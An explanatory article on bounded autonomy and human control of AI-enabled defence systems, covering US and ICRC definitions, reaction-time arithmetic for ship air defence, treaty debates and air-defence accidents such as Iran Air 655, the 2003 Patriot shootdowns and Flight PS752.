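# Containment of AI-enabled defence systems: bounded autonomy and ultimate human control

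## What are AI-enabled defence systems, and what does containing them mean?

AI-enabled defence systems are weapons, sensors and software that armed forces use to detect and respond to attacks, with a computer doing part of the work that people once did. Each protects a particular asset, such as a ship, an air base, a tank or a computer network. The main reason for building them is speed. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water at a distance of about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in just over a minute and a half. The crew and their machines have to notice it, identify it, choose a weapon and fire before it arrives.

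Much of this automation predates the current wave of AI. Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can run the whole sequence on their own. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, came later and does only part of the job.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose the missile is heading for a warship. To detect it, the ship's radar sends out pulses and collects the echoes. Most echoes come from waves, rain and birds, so a processor discards those that do not look like a solid moving object. The computer then links successive echoes into a track, which shows the object's speed, height and heading and predicts where it will be a few seconds later. Computers have done both detection and tracking for decades.

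Classification is harder, because the crew need to know both what the object is and whose it is. The computer compares the track with stored profiles. An airliner climbs steadily and keeps to an air route, while an anti-ship missile comes in low, fast and straight. The ship also sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since transponders fail and aircrews forget to switch them on.

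The next step is the decision, which consists of ranking the threats, matching a weapon to each, and giving permission to fire. Armed forces differ most over this step. On many systems, the computer recommends firing and a person presses the button; in an automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria. After launch, guidance is automatic because a person could not steer an interceptor at those speeds. The radar then checks whether the target has broken up. If it has not and there is time, the ship fires again.

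The Phalanx, an American gun for the close defence of ships, and its Dutch counterpart, the Goalkeeper, show how much this older software can do without AI. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen explains that the crew activates the gun, which then searches for, detects, tracks and engages anything that fits a preset profile, such as a range of speeds and angles of approach. Operators set the upper and lower limits. Sailors supervise the gun as it runs and could physically disable it if it stopped responding to commands. But because the gun identifies targets only by their profile, it would also target a friendly aircraft that matched.

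Defence systems use machine learning mainly to classify what their sensors detect. A small drone looks much like a bird on radar or a distant camera, and a network trained on thousands of examples can tell them apart better than hand-written rules. Machine learning also helps combine the feeds of many sensors, rank threats, and suggest which weapon to use against each target. It is less needed for flying the interceptor, which ordinary control equations already do well. None of these uses by itself changes how much a person decides. Schraagen gives the example of adding AI to a close-in gun so that it can tell friend from foe, which would perhaps make the gun more intelligent but hardly more autonomous.

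### The main families

Air defence on ships and on land is the oldest family of these systems. It ranges from guns that reach a mile or two to long-range missile batteries such as the American Patriot. These weapons are usually arranged in layers, so that the next layer can engage whatever gets past the outer one.

Counter-drone weapons do the same job against targets that are small, cheap and numerous. They find drones by radar, camera, sound or radio signal, and stop them with jamming, gunfire, lasers or other drones. Demand for these weapons is pressing, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them.

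Vehicle protection systems, such as the Israeli Trophy, sit on tanks. A small radar spots an incoming rocket, a computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. All this takes a fraction of a second, so the crew's only real decision is whether to have the system on.

Cyber defence software watches networks for signs of intrusion and can block traffic or cut off an infected machine without waiting for an analyst. Disconnecting the wrong server can leave a headquarters without information it needs, even though the software uses no physical force.

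Early warning and decision support systems have no weapons. Satellites and radars scan for missile launches, software assesses whether the signals are genuine, and other software presents options to a commander. These systems can cause harm only through the decisions of people who trust their output.

### Autonomy and the loop

Autonomy, in this field, is a system's ability to carry out a function, once activated, without further human input. The term describes individual functions more than whole machines. A missile battery, for example, may track targets on its own but wait for a person's approval before it fires. The two functions that matter most are selecting a target and applying force to it, which diplomats and lawyers call the critical functions. NATO's definition of autonomy, which Schraagen quotes, adds that the system works "within parameters established by programming", so even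 an autonomous system operates within bounds it did not set itself.

Three terms are usually used to describe how much control a person has over the system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a human supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the system is activated.

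The most influential official definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive first issued in 2012. They sort weapons by what the operator does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two categories below to terms such as "human in the loop".

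| Category in the directive | What the operator does | Nearest shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or the specific target group; the weapon engages only those | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the system, watches it, and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the system, which then selects and engages targets | Out of the loop |

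The second row is a subset of the department's wider class of autonomous weapons, which includes any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", whether or not somebody can override it. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even when a sailor supervises it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

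A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, provided that the operator chooses what to attack. The operator may choose a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A battery told to shoot down anything that flies like a cruise missile is therefore an autonomous weapon. An air-defence officer who approves an attack on four bombers now on the screen is using a semi-autonomous one, even without approving each shot, so the match with "in the loop" is looser than the table suggests.

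US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite this non-existent rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the 2012 version of the policy. The policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons either, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover cyber defence or most early warning and decision support.

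### The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the American definition, autonomous weapons have been at sea for more than forty years, but under some academic definitions none exist yet. Schraagen reviews one by the engineer David Kaber, which requires an autonomous agent to cope with its environment, work without help and set its own goals. The close-in guns on ships don't qualify because they don't set their own goals. Another definition, by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, requires a system that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. Schraagen objects that a weapon that rewrote its own rules would be too unpredictable for any responsible commander to accept, so definitions this demanding would exclude nearly all the weapons that armed forces use, even though those weapons would be just as lethal.

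Schraagen proposes "bounded autonomy", in which people decide what the system should do and within which constraints, and the platform acts on its own only inside those bounds. The idea suits air defence well. But Schraagen goes too far in concluding that the distinction between a missile aimed at one chosen target and a weapon that searches for a class of targets is superficial because people programmed the parameters in both cases. The distinction matters because a programmer who specified the profile of an anti-ship missile years ago did not choose the object now on the radar, which could be an airliner.

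A weapon's hardware does not determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to engage or abort. Makers and users can therefore run such a machine as semi-autonomous by policy, and a change of policy could quickly make it autonomous without any new parts.

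In 2026 the debate moved from machines to the software that connects them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials still picture a drone or a missile when they read the directive, while the choice of target is moving into software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. Its example is Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management system, which combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. It proposes counting as an autonomous weapon system any agent, whether in a munition or in software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

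There is a good case for this. The American test already depends on what a system does, and it would be odd if a program that picks targets escaped the rules because it ran on a server instead of inside a missile. But CSIS also wants the rules to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is far broader than its own definition. That would include a program that only recommends targets to an officer, who then approves them. Just Security, which prefers updating the existing definitions to overhauling them, says it is unclear how the current definitions would classify AI agents that draw up courses of action for commanders. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, so its wording may change.

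### Three meanings of containment

"Containment" is a loose word in defence writing and not a legal term. The directive's glossary has no entry for it. People use it for at least three different aims, all of which appear in the directive under other names.

One way to contain a system is to limit what it does. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Another way is to limit how far the consequences of a failure spread. The department asks designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not avoiding them by never firing. The third is to keep the power to stop the system, so operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions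 off.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A ship's gun that shoots down a friendly aircraft because the aircraft matched the target profile has stayed inside its limits. An off switch may work and still be used too late to stop a two-second burst. An interception can go to plan, and the other side may still mistake it for the start of an attack. A useful definition therefore has to cover all three tests. Containment means keeping a deployed system's actions, and their consequences, inside limits that people have set and can change or withdraw.

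Ultimate human control means that people decide whether, where and for how long a system may act, can stop it, and answer for the result. It does not require a person to approve every shot. US policy sets a similar standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The rival phrase in UN debates, "meaningful human control", means that human involvement must be real rather than nominal, but philosophers disagree about what makes it real.

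*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a general paper on AI, defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control exists at several levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, which helps explain why the two kinds of control can separate. A captain who puts the Phalanx in automatic gives up the choice of each shot but keeps the choice that matters more to the captain, whether the ship is defended and against what. The paper's definition also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so a captain who cannot see what the gun is doing, or cannot act on it in time, has little control beyond having given the order.

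### Why "defensive" describes a use

The word "defensive" describes how a system is used rather than what kind of machine it is. The US Navy's SM-6 missile shoots down aircraft and missiles and can also strike ships. Russian forces have fired S-300 air-defence missiles at targets on the ground in Ukraine. The software layer that CSIS describes would eventually choose targets and weapons for both offence and defence.

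The directive exempts certain supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if their *intended use* is local defence against equipment, such as protecting a crewed ship or base from an attack too fast or too large for people to handle shot by shot. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this had made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog. The wording does not require the vehicle to be guarding anything, so a gun on a robot advancing on an enemy position can count as local defence if a person supervises the gun and it fires only at equipment.

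## Why limit a defence system's autonomy instead of removing it?

The dispute over these weapons is about two critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. One option is to remove autonomy from both. The computer could still detect, track and recommend targets, and the interceptor could still steer itself, but a person would choose every target and approve every attack. The other option is to let the system select targets and fire on its own within limits that people set beforehand on target types, area, time, number of engagements and operating conditions. Armed forces that prefer limits argue mainly from the time available to respond, which is fairly easy to calculate for a ship.

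### The time budget

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. Because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, engineers calculate as if the Earth's radius were about 8,500 km, a third more than the real figure. A radar *h* metres above the sea then has its horizon at √(2 × 8,500,000 × *h*) metres, or about 4.12√*h* kilometres. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the radar can see it once the two meet:

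distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 km away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, it takes only 28 seconds.

A ship's crew cannot use all the time before a missile's impact to decide whether to fire, because the radar needs time to form a track and the interceptor needs time to fly out. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, an account of the US Navy's systems, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) wrote that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds. In their example, a supersonic missile took 20 seconds from horizon to impact, and they ruled out having a person in the loop.

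A rough calculation shows how those 15 seconds affect the number of interceptions a ship can attempt. Suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to form a track, interceptors average 700 metres a second, and the ship waits to see whether one has missed before it fires another. A person takes 15 seconds over each decision and a computer takes one second. The table counts only interceptions at least 2 km from the ship, since debris from closer ones could still hit it.

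| Missile speed | Horizon to impact | Shots if a person approves each | Shots if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 m/s | 28 seconds | 1 | 2 |

The extra shots matter because no single interceptor is reliable enough. If each shot has a chance *p* of destroying its target and the ship gets *m* shots at each missile, the chance of stopping one missile is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, and the chance of stopping all *n* missiles in a raid is [1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*]^*n*. With *p* at 0.8 and four missiles, the ship has a 41% chance of stopping them all with one shot at each, 85% with two and 97% with three. Prengaman and colleagues concluded that a ship typically needs three engagements per missile. The formula assumes that shots are independent, so it overstates the benefit of repeating the same kind of shot. A manoeuvre that defeats one interceptor will probably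 defeat the next.

On these numbers, a person has time to approve shots at a lone subsonic missile, but barely has time if the missile is supersonic. Defenders can get more warning from a radar on an aircraft. At 3,000 metres, it would detect the same sea-skimming missile about 235 km away, which gives 13 minutes' warning at the lower speed and nearly 4 at the higher. Decoys also help, and few people would object to a computer launching them. Prengaman and colleagues give figures for two missiles that arrive together and interceptors that work 80% of the time. Decoys that each lure a missile away 90% of the time, followed by a single shot, stop both missiles 95% of the time. Without decoys, the ship needs four shots to do slightly better. But a ship often has no radar aircraft overhead, and a decoy that fooled the last missile may not fool the next, so most navies want automatic fire in reserve.

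### Too many targets, and links that fail

A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can handle. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost together. Many ships could guide only a few interceptors at a time.

The officer also limits how many missiles the ship can engage in time. If six of the slower missiles cross the horizon at once and the officer needs 15 seconds for each, the officer finishes with the fifth after 80 seconds, including 5 seconds for tracking. The sixth hits the ship before the officer has finished with it. The officer could instead approve the whole raid in one decision, which US policy allows as an attack on a "specific target group". This works if the six tracks come in together over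 open sea, but it works badly near a coast, where Ousborne warned that dense airline traffic makes hostile and neutral tracks hard to tell apart.

Drones have made large raids cheap. Ukraine's air force counted 728 drones and decoys in a single night in July 2025. They came over several hours and across a whole country, and people aimed many of the guns and flew many of the interceptor drones used against them, so the total is weaker evidence for automatic fire than it looks. The need for automatic fire depends on how many targets one crew faces in the same minute, which national figures do not measure.

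Removing autonomy also works only if the operator can communicate with the weapon. A ship's gun is wired to its console, so an enemy cannot jam the order to fire, but a weapon on an uncrewed boat or a distant hilltop depends on a radio link. In Ukraine, jamming has cut so many of these links that by 2025 both armies were using drones that could lock on to a target and fly the last stretch without an operator. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list several AI-equipped weapons in use there, including the Lancet, a Russian exploding drone that can reportedly find targets by itself.

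Most of the autonomy used to cope with jamming is in guidance, though. If the operator picked out a tank before the drone lost its link, a person still selected the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Jamming becomes a reason for autonomous target selection only when a weapon has to find new targets after losing contact. Even then, an uncrewed boat that holds its fire when the link fails may be lost, but it has no crew on board to be killed. Jamming is therefore a weaker reason to let that boat fire on its own than the speed of an attack is to let a crewed ship do so.

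### Deciding earlier instead of faster

Operating limits let people make decisions beforehand, while they have time to think. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes how American ships do this with the Ship Self-Defense System, which connects a ship's sensors to its weapons. Officers enter the rules for semi-automatic and automatic fire in advance, then watch the system apply them.

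In an invented scenario from the Navy's planning documents, officers enter the rules in the evening. That night an aircraft leaves the airline traffic and launches missiles. The officers assess the targets and engage them in semi-automatic mode, then switch to fully automatic for the last ones. The scenario describes how the designers hoped the system would work, so its success is unsurprising. The division of labour still follows from the time available, because officers approve shots until there is too little time to do so, and the system then fires without their approval.

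A defence system that keeps some autonomy will occasionally fire automatically at the wrong thing, with little or no time for anyone to stop it. Prengaman and colleagues acknowledged this and called for setting a tolerable error rate for each action according to the harm a mistake could do. Pointing a radar at a false track does little damage, so the system may do that on weaker evidence than it needs to launch a missile.

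### The case for taking the machine out of the decision

The best-known moral objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports a joint appeal in which the two organisations called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross. On this view, when a weapon matches sensor readings to a profile, its victim is killed for fitting a pattern, and nobody has considered whether that particular person should die.

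In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, submitted as evidence to a British parliamentary committee, the political scientist Christian Enemark argues that detecting an object shaped like a rifle does not involve judging who is carrying it and why. A machine also cannot show mercy, as a soldier can by sparing an enemy whom the rules would allow him to kill.

Defenders of autonomy reply that artillery shells also kill people whom nobody has considered individually, and that machines feel no fear or anger and so might commit fewer atrocities. Enemark objects that this compares machines with the worst human conduct, and adds that both sides' claims about future outcomes are hard to substantiate. The dispute is irrelevant to most defensive systems because they target objects such as anti-ship missiles, which have no dignity to violate. The dignity objection matters when people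 are inside the target or are themselves the target.

A more practical worry is who would be responsible for a mistake. Suppose an automatic gun shoots down an airliner. The programmer wrote a general profile years earlier, the captain switched the gun on without knowing what would fly into range, and the supervising sailor had two seconds to react. Enemark warns against solving this by choosing someone in advance to take the blame. A person who could neither understand the system nor intervene is a scapegoat, and blaming them leaves the real fault uncorrected.

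In the ICRC's legal view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must judge beforehand whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation and for anything that might trigger it. This closes much of the gap in responsibility, provided the limits are tight enough for someone to think the possibilities through. A captain could do so for ten minutes on open water, but nobody could for a month over a city. The argument from responsibility therefore supports tight limits at least as well as it supports a ban. Requiring approval for each shot might make matters worse, since an officer with three seconds to press a button takes on the blame without gaining much control.

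Tight limits on a system's autonomy are little use if nobody knows what the system will do within them. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing, which the laws of war already forbid. The ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps learning after activation and swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a subtler failure that can affect ordinary trained networks. Developers might train a targeting system on landscapes from around the world, then test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The system could perform badly in the tropics even though its training data covered them, and its operators might not notice. They contrast such a system with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s that searches for radar signals as it flies and crashes into their source.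 The Harpy's tracking is simple, so its behaviour is easy to predict.

But a predictable weapon can still be used in unpredictable surroundings. The Harpy stays within its limits, attacking only radars in a set area for a set time. Enemark points out that it apparently cannot call off an attack if people unexpectedly walk up to the radar.

The scope of a ban on unpredictable weapons is unclear. The ICRC gives weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples. Under a broad reading, the ban would outlaw a gun that uses a fixed, well-tested network to tell drones from birds, but under a narrow one it would cover only systems that change during use. Defense One (2021) quoted an expert who expected the debate to centre on this question once states took up the proposal.

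### Whether limits last

Even good limits may not hold during a war or an arms race. Armed forces today mostly use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a supervisor watching. The ICRC sees several trends working against this restraint, including the spread of AI in targeting, the development of swarms, and forces' growing willingness to use these weapons against more kinds of targets and in more places.

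Enemark adds that if an operator can hand over a critical function by flicking a switch, there will always be a temptation to do so, and that changing a policy is far easier than re-engineering a weapon. Competition gives states a motive to hand over such functions. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, officials who do not know how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and may resist unilateral regulation for fear of losing an advantage. In 2023 the US widened its exemption for supervised defences, which fits this account but is only one change in one country's rules.

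Landmines are the main historical evidence. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most governments decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines outright in 1997. The number of victims fell a great deal. But military competition also affects the ban. The ICRC concedes that military powers are reluctant to give up these mines before their rivals do, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

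Blinding lasers are a more encouraging precedent for a ban, because states banned them before anyone had used them in battle. It is too late to do that for automatic ship guns, but it may not be for weapons that search for and attack people. Military competition is a good reason to write limits into law or build them into hardware, so that a commander under pressure cannot easily drop them. It doesn't justify preferring a ban, because the same pressure can lead states to break a ban too.

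### Who wants what

The campaign against "killer robots" seeks to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The treaty proposed by the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target people directly. Others could attack only objects that are military by nature, only away from civilians, and within limits on the duration, area and number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

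In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the same combination of two prohibitions and rules to ensure human control. Before the November 2026 UN conference on conventional weapons, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. After the conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, urged states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

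The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, largely because they say the existing laws of war already cover them. American diplomats have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. But few governments defend unlimited autonomy, and Enemark found that none in the UN talks had unambiguously advocated handing control entirely to AI. Some of this apparent agreement depends on how governments define autonomous weapons. Britain said that it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any, but its definition covered only systems that understood "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon did.

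The two camps hardly differ on a supervised gun that shoots at missiles over open sea. The ICRC counts close-in guns and vehicle protection systems as autonomous weapons, or as having autonomous modes, and cites their supervision as an example of the restraint that forces already practise. Such a gun could meet all the restrictions the ICRC proposes. It would not be exempt from them merely for being defensive, because the laws of war define an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

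Limits on autonomy are harder to agree on when civilians are nearby. A rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians would, if taken literally, forbid automatic fire in defence of a city, which is where civilians most need protecting. A person could approve the shot against a slow drone with a long approach, but there may be no time to do so for a rocket fired from just over the border. Supporters of the rule need to say whether, in that case, they would accept the risk from a falling interceptor or the risk from the rocket.

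The ICRC's proposal and US policy differ most over force against people. A sentry gun that fires at intruders on its own would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal, whoever supervised it, while US policy would subject it to senior review. The case for the ban is strong here because soldiers gain legal protection when they are surrendering or badly wounded, and no general target profile can capture all the ways in which people surrender. Defences against missiles do not face this problem. The argument that humans have too little time to decide is also weakest here, since an intruder on foot usually gives a guard enough time to look.

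A ban on targeting humans directly would not cover crewed aircraft such as bombers, because they are objects, even though shooting one down may well kill its crew. This exception looks arbitrary if the reason for the ban is dignity. It makes more sense if the reason is that a person's status is hard to judge, because a bomber on a combat mission is a military target from take-off to landing.

### Drones and computer networks

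The need to react quickly is a poor reason to automate the defence against most long-range drones. The ones Russia uses most against Ukraine fly at about 50 metres a second. One flying at a height of 100 metres would come over the horizon of a radar mounted 20 metres above the ground when it was nearly 60 km away, and would then take 20 minutes to arrive.

Small drones are slow too, but they are hard to see. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres a second and detected only 1 km away leaves 50 seconds to respond. A faster attack drone at 40 metres a second leaves 25, less than the supersonic missile leaves the ship. The time argument therefore applies to late detections and crowded raids, but not to counter-drone defence as a whole. A crew with one slow drone on the screen has time to check what it is. There is also more reason to automate a jammer than a gun, because jamming the wrong drone usually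 does less harm than firing a cannon over houses.

Some attacks on computer networks leave even less time. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, at first doubled its infections about every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. No analyst could approve each block at that rate. Other attackers spend months inside a network before doing damage, so waiting a few minutes for an analyst does little harm.

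Mistakes in cyber defence are also usually easier to reverse than mistakes in missile defence. An operator can usually reconnect a machine that the software wrongly cut off, although a hospital, for example, may suffer in the meantime. Nobody can undo an interceptor hitting an airliner. It is therefore reasonable to allow defensive software more autonomy inside the defender's own network than a missile battery gets. This does not justify letting the software strike back at the attacker's computers, because once it has blocked the attack, a person has time to decide whether to retaliate.

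## What has gone wrong with automated air defence and early warning?

Air defences have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft, sometimes because a computer misclassified the target and sometimes because people misread correct information from the computer. These accidents are a test of the two usual remedies, tighter limits on the machine and human approval of each shot. A person approved the shot in most of the shootings that official inquiries have documented.

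### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the Airbus down with two missiles. The attack killed 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

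The Vincennes's Aegis system, which links radar to the ship's weapons, had tracked the airliner correctly. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the Aegis tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside its airway and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew had told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed.

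The first error came from the way one console worked. An operator could select an aircraft and query its transponder, but the area from which the console accepted replies did not move with the aircraft. The operator left that area over the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied, and that single reply led to the airliner being misidentified as an F-14.

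The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. In the last minute a sailor kept calling out falling altitudes, although his own screen would have shown a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment": a man already convinced that an attack was under way had unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The officer advising the captain had the true altitude on his console but did not check it. The captain's large display could not show altitude in real time.

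The captain had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. Fogarty judged that the captain had acted prudently on what his crew told him, but might not have fired had he relied on the computer alone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive, but Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, doubted it. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could still attack, but altitude was one of the few available clues that pointed to an airliner. He also recommended better displays and a rule that a senior officer confirm such reports before the captain fires.

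The armed forces investigated themselves and reached findings favourable to the captain. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been inside Iranian waters, which the published report had not disclosed.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. This time the computers were wrong.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a battery's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet.

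The electronic identification check then failed. The Tornado's encrypted transponder did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, and the battery had never loaded the codes for the unencrypted transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

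A safeguard added after the Tornado was shot down contributed to the second shooting. Hawley, who worked on these systems as an Army psychologist for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and instead found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

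A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), examined both shootings, along with an American aircraft's attack on a Patriot battery it mistook for an enemy one. The panel considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel concluded that largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for those conditions.

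A little arithmetic shows why. If *F* friendly flights each have a chance *f* of drawing fire, and the system engages all *E* enemy missiles, the share of its engagements aimed at friends is:

*Ff* / (*Ff* + *E*)

Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights make *f* about 1 in 20,500. Patriot also engaged nine enemy missiles, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistaken, even though it left 99.995% of friendly flights alone. At the same error rate, battles with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights each would produce only about one mistaken engagement in every 40 battles. This estimate of *f* is too low, since many of the flights never came near a battery, but the share of mistaken engagements still depends on the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles.

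### The South African gun, 2007

In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at the South African army's Lohatlha training ground swung out of control while firing, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken pin in the mechanism that turned the gun. Journalists initially suspected the gun's computer, and writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident.

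The accident is better evidence about containment than about machines choosing targets, because the gun had not selected anybody. A physical stop limiting how far the barrels could turn would probably have protected the soldiers whether a pin or the software had failed.

### Flight 752, 2020

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews were expecting retaliation, and one crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

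Iranian investigators found that the crew made the first mistake after the battery moved to a new position before dawn. They did not realign the radar properly, so it showed aircraft in the wrong direction. The error was 105 degrees according to Iran's final report, and 107 according to an earlier report cited by DW. As a result, an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport seemed to be coming from the southwest.

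The operator classed the aircraft as a threat and tried to reach his coordination centre, but got no answer. Iranian procedure forbade him to fire without an order, according to a passage of the earlier report that OPSGROUP quotes, but he fired anyway. Air traffic controllers could see the aircraft following its assigned route, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), but nobody told him.

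The misalignment account does not explain why the crew fired on Flight PS752 and not on earlier flights. FlightGlobal pointed out that the crew had let four flights from the same airport pass after the battery moved. Canadian investigators argued in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that such a large misalignment should have been obvious to the battery's commanders, who had very likely helped identify earlier departures. Almost everything known about the crew's actions comes from Iran, so outsiders cannot settle the question. The legal dispute also continues. In April 2025 the International Court of Justice (2025) announced that Iran had appealed against a decision allowing the UN civil aviation agency's council to hear a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain.

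### The Red Sea and the Iran war

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet, and nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

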